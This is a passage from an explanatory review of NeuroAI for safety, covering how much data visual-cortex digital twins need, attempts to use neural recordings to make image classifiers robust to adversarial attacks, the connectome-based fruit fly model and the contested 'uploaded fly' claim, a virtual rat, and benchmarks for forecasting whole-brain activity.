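The slopes determine how much more data an improvement would take. Sigmoid(0) is 50% and sigmoid(ln 4) is 80%, so going from 50% to 80% requires multiplying the data by 4^(1/a), where a is the slope. That is about 3.4 times as much data for a readout (a = 1.13) and about 10,000 times as much for a core (a = 0.15). Doubling the data would raise a readout from 50% to about 69%, but a core only to about 53%.

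Data for a core is measured in neuron-hours, the number of neurons multiplied by the recording time, so laboratories can reach a large total by pooling many animals. But if a core reached 50% with 1,000 neuron-hours, it would need about 10 million to reach 80%, roughly three times the 3.3 million publicly available for all species and brain areas. The final score for a neuron is roughly the product of the core's limit and the readout's own score, so if both were at 80%, the model would explain only about 64% of the variance.

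The factor of 10,000 is only a rough estimate, because it extends a curve fitted to one study far beyond that study's data, and a better network design could change the slope. Still, the slow improvement that Willeke and colleagues measured suggests that cores need a great deal of data, though a laboratory has to train a good core only once. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two or three hours of recording will be enough to model single neurons in the visual areas of mice and macaques, provided the core is trained on data from many sessions and animals. They leave open whether higher areas will take longer.

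Digital twins of the human visual cortex are further off because surgeons rarely place electrodes there. The roadmap suggests adapting a macaque model with non-invasive human data. It describes this as more feasible than training directly on fMRI, since many different models can fit such coarse data equally well.

### Passing robustness from brains to AI

The safety argument for sensory twins is that a network which represents images as a brain does might also resist adversarial examples. To create one, an attacker looks for the small change τ to an image x that most increases the network's loss:

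maximise L(f(x + τ), y), subject to ‖τ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. In a common version, the limit applies to each pixel separately. With ε = 3/255, no pixel may change by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that people can hardly see. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used attack, changes the image in many small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and brings the total change back within the limit whenever it goes over.

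The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network during training and teach it the correct labels. This takes a lot of computing power. Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, required about as much as GPT-3.5 to train, and were still less robust than people.

One explanation for this weakness is that images contain many features that predict the correct label but stop doing so after a tiny change. An ordinary network uses them because they work on its training data. Evolution may have led animals to rely on more stable features, since they had to recognise things under many conditions. If so, neural recordings would contain information about which features to use.

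The direct test would be to train a network on a large scale only to imitate neurons, and then attack it. Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this. Four earlier studies instead used neural data as a regulariser, an addition to training that favours some solutions over others. In the simplest version, training minimises L_label + λ · L_brain, where L_brain measures how far the network's internal activity departs from the neural data and λ sets how much L_brain counts.

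The studies used the data in different ways. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) trained a network to treat two images as similar if they produced similar activity in mouse V1. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) trained a network to label images and predict the responses of macaque neurons at the same time. Another group matched a network's activity to recordings from macaque IT. Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed stage modelled on macaque V1 in front of standard networks. The table gives the accuracy gains the roadmap lists for each.

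| Study | Neural data | Test | Gain over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* | 8,000 mouse V1 neurons, 5,100 images | Random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| Network matched to macaque IT | 188 neurons, 2,880 images | PGD attack | 9.6% to 20.9% |
| First stage modelled on macaque V1 | 102 neurons, 450 textures and noise patterns | Strong PGD attack | 18.1% to 37.1% |
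| *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* | 458 macaque V1 neurons, 24,075 images | Distorted images | 9.0% |

The gains are large, but only two of the studies tested adversarial attacks. The IT study measured its 20.9% gain against an attack with an ε of 0.001. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a twelfth of 3/255 and less than one step of brightness. The table also compares every network with an undefended one, so it doesn't show whether neural data can do better than adversarial training.

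### A simulation with an artificial teacher

Nobody has a complete theory of why these methods work. The networks learned from the brain's responses to normal images, so it is not obvious why they should cope better with altered ones. Mineault and colleagues investigated this with a simulation that replaced the brain with a robust artificial network, the teacher, which could supply unlimited data, unlike a brain.

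They used MNIST-1D, a simple artificial task in which each digit is a sequence of 40 numbers, and made the teacher robust through adversarial training. They then trained student networks of the same design. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels. Others also had to match its internal representations. For each layer, they calculated how similar the teacher's activity was for every pair of inputs, and penalised the student if its pattern of similarities differed. These students learned only from unaltered inputs. They also gave some students adversarial training.

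With the smallest training set and an attack of ε = 0.16, the students reached the following accuracies:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matched representations | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the representations therefore recovered most of the benefit of adversarial training without showing the student any attacks. This supports the idea that robustness can pass from one network to another through normal images. But adversarial training worked better, and adding matched representations to it gained at most about 1 percentage point. Mineault and colleagues note that even this gain could be valuable, because achieving it with adversarial training alone might take about twice the computing power.

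A second simulation with CIFAR-10 added random noise to the teacher's activity, equal to 5% or 10% of the activity's size, to imitate imperfect recordings. The benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. A digital twin could help, because it predicts a neuron's typical response and so filters out much of the noise. This only works if the twin is accurate, so the large amount of data that cores require is also an obstacle to robustness.

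The simulation was favourable in other ways too. The teacher and student had the same design, so the student could certainly form the same representations, whereas an artificial network may be unable to reproduce a brain's. The teacher had also learned to resist the general kind of attack that the team used in the test. Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to more robust AI, and see more hope in discovering principles that could inspire new defences.

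### Newer tests

More recently, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addressed one of the main objections, that any extra constraint on a network might make it more robust, whether or not it came from a brain. The study tested networks trained to make their activity more like that recorded from seven areas of the human visual system. Networks guided by later areas resisted attacks better than those guided by V1. All of them did better than an ordinary network, a network guided by random noise, and networks trained with the brain responses assigned to the wrong images. The shuffled responses came from the same brains and differed only in which images they were paired with, so the benefit must have depended on the information the brain activity carried about each image.

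Shao and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for the benefit, that brain data makes networks rely less on fine texture and more on coarse shapes. The guided networks did rely more on coarse patterns, and also on a middle range of detail that people use to recognise objects. Across the networks, reliance on the middle range correlated with robustness at 0.98. The team then trained new networks on altered images that pushed them towards one range or the other. Favouring the middle range did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so, while favouring coarse patterns helped only modestly. Engineers therefore still don't know which property of the brain's representations to copy. None of the comparison networks had received adversarial training, so the study also doesn't show whether brain data can improve on the best defences.

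Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, approached the problem mathematically. They measured the value of brain recordings by the number of extra labelled examples that would improve a model equally. In their simplified linear model, this value approaches a ceiling as the amounts of brain data and labelled data grow:

v = σ²(D − d)² / (D · m²)

D is the number of dimensions of the input, d is the number that the recorded brain activity responds to, σ² is the noise in the labels, and m measures how much of the task depends on features missing from the recordings. With D = 1,000, d = 100, σ² = 1 and m = 0.05, no amount of brain data could be worth more than 324,000 labelled examples. Doubling m to 0.1 would lower that limit to 81,000. Brain data would therefore help most when labels are scarce, and would make little difference to a system that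 already has billions of examples.

In this model, brain data helps by showing which changes in the input the brain ignores, and which the network can therefore safely ignore too. That could make a network more robust to many unfamiliar inputs. For adversarial inputs, however, Lewis and colleagues found that brain data can make the network perform worse. They also found that completely irrelevant brain data can help slightly, so controls like the shuffled responses are necessary. Real brains and networks are far from linear, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how large the effects will be.

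There may also be less to learn from brains than the argument assumes. Mineault and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Chong Guo and co-authors, who argued that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as the corresponding neurons in the brain. To settle this, experimenters would have to record how neurons respond to adversarial images, and the roadmap lists the lack of such measurements as a bottleneck.

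More robust networks aren't always more similar to the brain either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared adversarially trained networks with macaque V4 and IT, and found that their representations diverged from those of both the brain and ordinary networks. On other measures, adversarially trained networks look more brain-like. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) counts one among the leading models of the visual pathway that includes IT, and uses it to predict the responses of IT neurons. The two results are compatible because a network can contain the features needed to predict neurons and still use them differently from the brain when it classifies an image.

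Neuroscientists have begun to use robust AI models to build better models of the brain. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a digital twin of macaque V4 whose core was taken from an adversarially robust image classifier. If a classifier trained with the help of such a twin resisted attacks, researchers would have to check whether the resistance came from the monkey's neural data or from the core's adversarial training.

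## A fruit fly simulated from its wiring diagram

The digital twins of the visual cortex learned from recordings, but other brain models start from the connectome, and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has become their main test case. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, published the wiring of an adult female's whole brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It has 139,255 neurons and around 50 million chemical synapses, according to the University of Vermont's *Larner scientist maps fruit fly brain*. Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) reports that software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

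The map lists which neurons connect and through how many synapses. To turn it into a running model, researchers also need a strength for every connection and a rule for how a neuron responds to its input.

### From the map to a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made about the simplest choices possible. They used an earlier release of the map, with 127,400 neurons, and applied the same rule to all of them. In this rule, called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, input raises a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if enough input arrives before that happens:

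dv/dt = (V_rest − v + g) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input from other neurons, also in millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and determines how quickly the voltage follows the input. τ is 5 milliseconds and determines how quickly the input fades. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, and its voltage returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the value of g in each neuron it connects to changes by

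w = s · n · 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses in the connection, and s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. A spike that arrives through ten excitatory synapses therefore raises g by 2.75 mV. Solving the equations shows that the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later, only 0.43 mV above rest, because the input fades before the voltage can catch up. Firing takes a rise of 7 mV, so a resting neuron needs input through about 160 synapses at the same moment.

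The signs come from a separate program that uses each synapse's appearance to predict which chemical transmitter it releases. If more than half of a neuron's synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory. It treats all others as excitatory, including the 7% of neurons that probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, whose real effects are more complicated.

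The team tuned only one number, the 0.275 mV, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other electrical values came from earlier studies, and the model needed no training. Simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### Checking the model against living flies

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only 1 of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

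Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model predicted that all ten would respond to sugar and that eight could activate MN9. It did less well at predicting which neurons feeding depends on. In experiments, silencing any one of five of these types had reduced feeding, but in the model, only three of the five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced.

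The model also made a new prediction, that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits MN9, although not enough to stop it from responding to strong sugar. Other researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The team then used light to activate the neurons in living flies. As predicted, the flies extended the proboscis less often for a weak sugar solution but still extended it for a strong one.

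The team also used the model to study grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae with its front legs. They activated 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model and found the same small circuit that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. Two groups of these neurons connect to the same brain cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the cell, and calcium imaging confirmed this. Someone looking only at the synapse counts would have expected both groups to excite it. Three inhibitory neurons may cancel the second group's effect, but the team has not yet tested that explanation in flies.

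Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The figure matches one of the study's experiments, which tested 106 types of neuron in the fly's main feeding area. For each type, the team predicted whether activating it would make MN9 fire, then activated it in ten flies to see whether they lifted the proboscis.

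| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%). But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so always answering "no" would have been right for 92 (87%). The model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, it was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment. That is impressive for a model with one tuned number, but these scores cover narrow questions about two reflexes, not how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

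### Training the values that the map leaves out

Shiu and colleagues assumed that every synapse has the same strength. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead used machine learning to estimate the values missing from the wiring diagram. Their network covers 64 types of neuron in the part of the visual system that detects motion. They kept the wiring fixed and assumed that neurons of the same type share their properties, which left 734 values to estimate, including how quickly each type responds and how strong the synapses are between one type and another.

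A training program adjusted these numbers until the network could detect motion in video. The program used no recordings of neural activity, yet the trained network's activity matched the results of dozens of earlier experiments on real flies. This suggests that the wiring and a task can together determine much of what the map leaves out.

The method works only if researchers know what a circuit is for. Detecting motion is a plausible task for this part of the visual system, but many other circuits have no obvious task. The simpler model doesn't require a known task, so it can cover the whole brain.

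### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one, connected both models to a simulated body. Philip Shiu, first author of the 2024 study, is Eon's head of engineering. The company released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

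Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events from the body to the brain model and commands from the brain model to the body. The parts came from different places:

| Part of the system | Origin |
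|---|---|
| Links from taste and touch neurons to the neurons that trigger behaviour | The connectome, through Shiu's model |
| How strongly a stimulus activates sensory neurons, and how strongly a command neuron affects speed or turning | Eon's engineers, who set these values by hand |
| Leg movements in walking and grooming | NeuroMechFly's controllers, including walking controllers trained to imitate real flies |
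| Activity in the visual system | The network of Lappalainen and colleagues, with little influence on behaviour so far |

The brain model therefore selected a behaviour, and the body's controllers carried it out. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements, but FlyWire's map does not include the cord. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward.

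The connectome did contribute the links between stimulus and behaviour. Judging by the 2024 shuffling test, a fly with scrambled wiring would rarely have eaten when it tasted sugar. But Shiu and colleagues had already demonstrated those links in a brain model without a body, so the video adds little evidence about the brain. Eon's account also includes no comparison with shuffled or random wiring.

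In announcing the fly, Andregg credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". This is almost certainly the share of predictions in the 2024 study that were correct. Most of those predictions were about the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons. The figure did not come from comparing the virtual fly's behaviour with that of real flies.

Researchers objected both to the claim and to how little the company had published. When The Verge consulted specialists for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), there were videos, posts and an explanation from Eon, but no scientific paper. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said the claim was not credible and called for tests against real data using clearly defined measures. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, and that its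 model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. Nayebi's criticism is partly too harsh, because the model includes predicted transmitters and uses synapse counts in place of measured strengths.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the fly vision network, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body in the same way. The magazine attributes that connection to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, but Eon's account mentions hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection holds for walking either way, because the controllers could already make the body walk. In the same article, Shiu accepted that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and suggested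 calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd counterexample by connecting a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning took place in the trained network. Their model differs from Eon's, but it shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence that a simulated brain is accurate.

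Even supporters of brain emulation criticised Eon's claim. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in skills can hide errors in a brain model, and that researchers should compare the model's neural activity with that of real flies.

A newer map could remove one of the main obstacles. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon used it to demonstrate virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the code behind several of these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. In one, a rhythm game, the fly could play only the one piece of music it had learned and made little use of what it saw. In others, the performance came mostly from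 a flexible trained network.

### How much detail a model needs

Andregg sees the fly simulation as evidence that a brain's architecture holds most of the information an emulation needs, so a simple neuron model is enough. Shiu and colleagues tested how much some of the details matter by altering their model and repeating the 164 predictions. When they changed the strength of all synapses, they adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

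| Change to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| All synapses 30% weaker | 85% |
| All synapses 30% stronger | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% weaker relative to excitation | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger relative to excitation | 89% |

These changes made little difference. But treating glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in the model and raised the false positive rate in the proboscis experiment from 1% to 16%. For these reflexes, whether a connection excites or inhibits mattered more than its exact strength. However, the tests were too coarse to reveal most errors in timing or firing rate, and the team does not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

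Such a crude model may work because the circuits for feeding and grooming are fairly self-contained. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyzed the fly's wiring and found that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the brain's activity. If so, an error in modeling one circuit would have little effect on another. To confirm this, experimenters would have to stimulate neurons and measure how far the effects spread.

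The model's failures give a better idea of what it is missing. All its neurons are silent until they receive input, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In living flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend. Phantom appears to do this by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron that otherwise suppresses the feeding circuit. The model cannot reproduce this because the second neuron is already silent at rest.

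A second failure involved neuromodulators, the slower or farther-reaching signalling molecules that recordings of spikes also miss. The model did not predict that feeding depends on a type of neuron called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small proteins that act as signals. When they suppressed, only in those neurons, a gene needed to process neuropeptides, the flies fed less, as they did when the team silenced Usnea altogether. A map of synapses doesn't show where such chemicals travel or what they do. The images also don't reveal gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one neuron to another. Shiu and colleagues think signalling outside synapses is one reason why neural activity in *C. elegans* often differs from what the worm's wiring diagram would predict.

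The wiring diagram also leaves out synaptic strength, and two connections with the same number of synapses can pass different amounts of current. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections with more than ten synapses, or that supplied more than 1% of a neuron's input, were nearly always present in both. But the exact synapse counts varied surprisingly between the flies, and even within one brain. A model of a typical fly may need only the larger connections, but an emulation of a particular fly would probably also need the ways its connections differ from other flies', and nobody knows which of those differences matter.

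The model's connections also never change, so it cannot learn. It leaves out hunger and thirst, which alter how a real fly responds to sugar and water.

More detail within each neuron may be less important. The roadmap discusses two versions of a model of mouse V1 with about 230,000 neurons. One gives neurons realistic branching shapes and electrical properties, while the other reduces each neuron to a single point, much as the fly model does. The two versions gave consistent results, which is encouraging for simulating large brains because the simpler version needs far less computing power. But both use the same plan of connections, so their agreement cannot show whether neuromodulators or learning matter. The fly model's clearest failures also involved missing signals and background activity, which more realistic branches would not supply. Measuring those signals therefore seems more useful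 than simulating each cell in finer detail, at least for the fly.

### What a fly model can contribute to AI safety

Andregg presents the simulated fly as a first step towards uploading people so that they could keep up with superintelligent AI. He says a successful human upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". This argument assumes that copying a brain's structure also copies the behaviour that depends on it.

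The fly is a good animal for testing that assumption because experimenters can activate or silence many individual types of neuron in living flies and compare the results with a model's predictions. If models of the fly kept failing even with better data on its chemistry, a faithful emulation of a human brain would look much less likely.

Success would be weaker evidence in the other direction. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, has claimed that after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". But Mineault points out that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does and is similar from one fly to the next, whereas much in the mammalian cortex depends on learning. A person's memories and values depend on learning, which the current fly model omits, so even a perfect prediction of when a fly extends its proboscis would not show whether an emulated person would keep their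 values.

The fly also lacks most of the human traits that the roadmap hopes to copy, such as working out what a speaker means. It is probably most useful to safety for developing tests that distinguish an accurate copy from a good imitation. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing, behaves like a real one, and whether the model carries the memories of an individual fly. Because researchers can manipulate a real fly's neurons, they can find out whether such tests work before anyone has to rely on them to judge a copy of a human mind.

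## Virtual animals and models that forecast brain activity

Unlike the fly models, which start from a wiring diagram, an embodied digital twin starts from recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour. Engineers train a network on these recordings and run it in a simulated body, without necessarily reproducing the underlying circuits. Mineault and colleagues imagine combining a sensory digital twin, which would process sensory input, with a network trained on brain activity and movement, which would act as the basic controller. Practice in a virtual world would then cover situations missing from the recordings. They compare this to how companies build chatbots, training them first to imitate text and then on human feedback.

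So far, researchers have mostly modeled bodies and brain activity separately. The best-known virtual rat has a realistic body but learned only from movement, while the models that forecast brain activity usually have no body.

### The virtual rat

Merel and colleagues built the first version of the rat in MuJoCo, a physics engine (software that calculates how objects move when forces act on them), and trained it by trial and error on several tasks. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* reused this body and gives its specifications. The body has 67 bones, based on average measurements from seven real rats. At each step, the controller receives 148 numbers for the joints' positions and speeds and returns 38 torques, the turning forces that move the joints.

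Diego Aldarondo and colleagues gave a more advanced version of the rat a different task, which was to copy the movements of real rats. The general method has four steps:

1. Cameras film a rat as it moves around freely, and software estimates the position of points on its body in each frame.
2. A program finds the joint angles that bring the same points on the virtual skeleton as close as possible to the recorded ones. This produces a sequence of target postures.
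3. A network called the policy receives the upcoming targets and the current state of the virtual body, and chooses the torques. The physics engine works out how the body moves as a result.
4. The training program rewards the policy when the body matches the target. A second network, the value network, estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps the program judge each choice.

Aldarondo has since helped develop an open-source platform for this kind of work, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented in *MIMIC-MJX*.

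The recordings contain postures but no forces, so the policy has to work out which forces produce a desired movement. Engineers call this calculation inverse dynamics. For a single limb that hangs from a joint, the required torque is

τ = I·α + m·g·l·sin θ

where I is the limb's resistance to rotation, α its angular acceleration, m its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the distance from the joint to its centre of mass, and θ its angle from straight down. Holding the limb out horizontally takes a torque of m·g·l, and letting it hang takes none. A camera would record no movement in either case, so a network that computes torques needs information that movement alone does not provide.

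The team then compared the networks' activity with recordings from the motor cortex and the dorsal striatum, two parts of the rat brain that control movement. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, the inverse dynamics model fitted the recorded activity better than alternative models of what the neurons might represent.

The networks learned from movement, not from neural data, so the resemblance must have come from the body and the task. This gives some support to the idea that a realistic body pushes a network towards brain-like solutions, but it also raises the question of how much brain data would add. Because real rats supplied the target postures, the experiment shows something about how a brain controls a body but very little about how it chooses goals, which matters more for safety.

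Virtual bodies now exist for worms, flies, larval zebrafish, mice, rats, macaques and humans. Senses are harder to simulate. A virtual camera can roughly replace an eye, but rats depend heavily on their whiskers, and experimenters struggle to measure the forces at the base of each whisker in a freely moving animal. Smell is also difficult to simulate.

### Predicting the next moment of brain activity

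The other main part of an embodied twin is a model that predicts brain activity from its own past. If x(t) is the list of all recorded neurons' activity at step t, the model learns a function

x̂(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−C+1))

where C is the number of past steps it receives, known as the context. To forecast further ahead, a program can feed each prediction back in as if it were a recording, just as a language model extends a text word by word. Several past steps are useful because they can reveal things that nobody measured. One photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two do.

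Foundation models of neural data apply this idea, or the related task of filling in hidden parts of a recording, to many recordings at once. Neurons in different animals do not correspond one to one, so *POCO* (Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives every neuron its own learned list of numbers. One part of the model forecasts each neuron's activity from its own history, and another adjusts each forecast using a summary of the whole population's activity. The team trained it on calcium imaging from zebrafish, mice and worms, typically using 48 time steps to predict the next 16. The learned numbers grouped neurons by brain region, even though the team supplied no anatomical labels.

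Calcium signals change slowly, so simply repeating the last observed value is a strong forecast. Duan and colleagues therefore scored models by how far they improved on it:

score = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error from repeating the last value)

The table compares POCO with a simpler network that uses only each neuron's own past activity. Both were trained on many recordings of zebrafish. "Shared patterns" are the 512 strongest principal components of the activity.

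| Zebrafish dataset | What the model predicts | POCO | Own history only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deisseroth laboratory | Shared patterns | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| Ahrens laboratory | Shared patterns | 0.440 | 0.370 |
| Deisseroth laboratory | Single neurons | 0.251 | 0.254 |
| Ahrens laboratory | Single neurons | 0.429 | 0.417 |

Information about the rest of the brain clearly improved forecasts of shared patterns but barely improved forecasts of single neurons' activity. Context beyond about 12 steps also helped little. A model can therefore forecast calcium signals fairly well while learning rather little about how neurons influence one another, which an embodied twin would need to capture.

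### A forecasting benchmark for a whole brain

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) created *ZAPBench*, a public test for such models. They placed a larval zebrafish in a virtual reality setup with its head fixed and its tail free. Electrical signals from the tail controlled how fast the scene moved, so the fish could "swim" through it. Over about two hours, the fish experienced nine visual conditions, such as flashes, moving dots and darkness, while a light-sheet microscope recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons at 7,879 time steps of 0.914 seconds each.

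A model receives either 4 steps of activity (about 4 seconds) or 256 steps (about 4 minutes) and forecasts the next 32 steps (about 29 seconds). The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity over all neurons. The team used 70% of the data from eight conditions for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. They kept the ninth condition entirely for testing, to see how well models forecast activity in a condition absent from their training data.

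Two simple baselines help in judging the scores. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts each neuron's average response at that point in the stimulus cycle, which is possible because the experimenters repeated many stimuli. Most models beat both, but with short context, only 53 of 120 model runs beat the stimulus baseline at the longest range.

With short context, a network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video predicted best, especially one step ahead. It could use spatial information that is lost when software reduces each neuron to a single series of activity values. With long context, the leading models performed about equally well, including one that predicted each neuron's activity only from that neuron's past. In the unfamiliar condition, the video model still had an advantage one step ahead, but not at longer ranges.

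More recent entries came from AI systems that write software. Google's ERA, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and a search procedure to decide which version to improve next. With short context, its first model beat the video model at every range except one step ahead, and a second model then took the lead there too. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, tested a similar commercial system and gives the one-step errors for all three:

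| Model | Error one step ahead | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Video model | 0.0182 | 36 hours on 16 A100 processors |
| ERA | 0.0176 | Under 2 hours on one T4 processor |
| Aster | 0.0182 | At most 3 hours on one T4 processor |

The saving in training time is very large, but it leaves out the search, which took Aster 34 attempts over about two and a half days. The gain in accuracy is only about 3%, and it's hard to say how much more is possible. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because chemical release at synapses is partly random, the microscope does not show neuromodulators, and the experimenters did not control what the fish smelled or heard. Lueckmann and colleagues do not know how large those errors would be.

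None of these models is an embodied twin. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the video model has no body or surroundings and does not represent how brain activity moves the tail. They consider its need for large amounts of data the main remaining challenge. The benchmark may become more useful when specialists finish mapping the wiring of the same fish. Modellers could then combine the activity and connections of one vertebrate brain for the first time.

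### Weather and climate

Chaos limits how far ahead any model can forecast, and better measurements help less than one might expect. If a small initial error δ₀ doubles every T seconds, the forecast stays within a tolerance ε for

t = T · log₂(ε/δ₀)

If the error's doubling time, T, is one second, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 3.3 seconds. Mineault and colleagues describe brains as systems at the edge of chaos, so even a very good digital twin could diverge from the animal it imitates.

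They compare this with meteorology. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but they can say how rainy that time of year usually is. Similarly, a twin might predict neural "weather" for a few seconds but reproduce the neural "climate", the range of activity and behaviour typical of the animal, for much longer.

A model trained to minimise absolute error may misrepresent the long-run statistics of neural activity. Suppose a neuron has a 70% chance of being silent (0) and a 30% chance of being active (1), and nothing in the past shows which it will be. Predicting 0 every time gives the lowest average error, 0.3, but the neuron would then stay silent throughout a simulation. Lueckmann and colleagues accept that their measure captures little of the distribution of activity, and suggest adding measures of its rhythms and its correlation over time.

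Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often the animal and the model are in each state:

D = Σ P(s) · ln(P(s)/Q(s))

P(s) is the share of time the animal spends in state s, and Q(s) is the model's share. If a fish swims 20% of the time and its model swims 10%, D is about 0.04. A perfect match gives 0. But a model that matched the animal's time in each state and switched between states in a random order would also score 0, so researchers need to test the order of states as well.

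*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) includes checks of both kinds. The model's average error in predicting spike probabilities one step ahead was below 0.02, its average firing matched the recordings, and its activity did not die out or explode when it ran on its own predictions. The low error may be less impressive than it looks, since predicting silence also gives a low error if most neurons rarely fire. The model used different data and units from ZAPBench, so the scores aren't comparable.

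For behaviour, Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). The test is whether an artificial animal can deal with the physical world as skilfully as a living one. In the roadmap's version, an observer tries to tell a virtual animal from a real one in a virtual environment. A virtual beaver would have to do what beavers typically do, including in surroundings where it had not trained, but it would not have to match exactly what a particular beaver did next.

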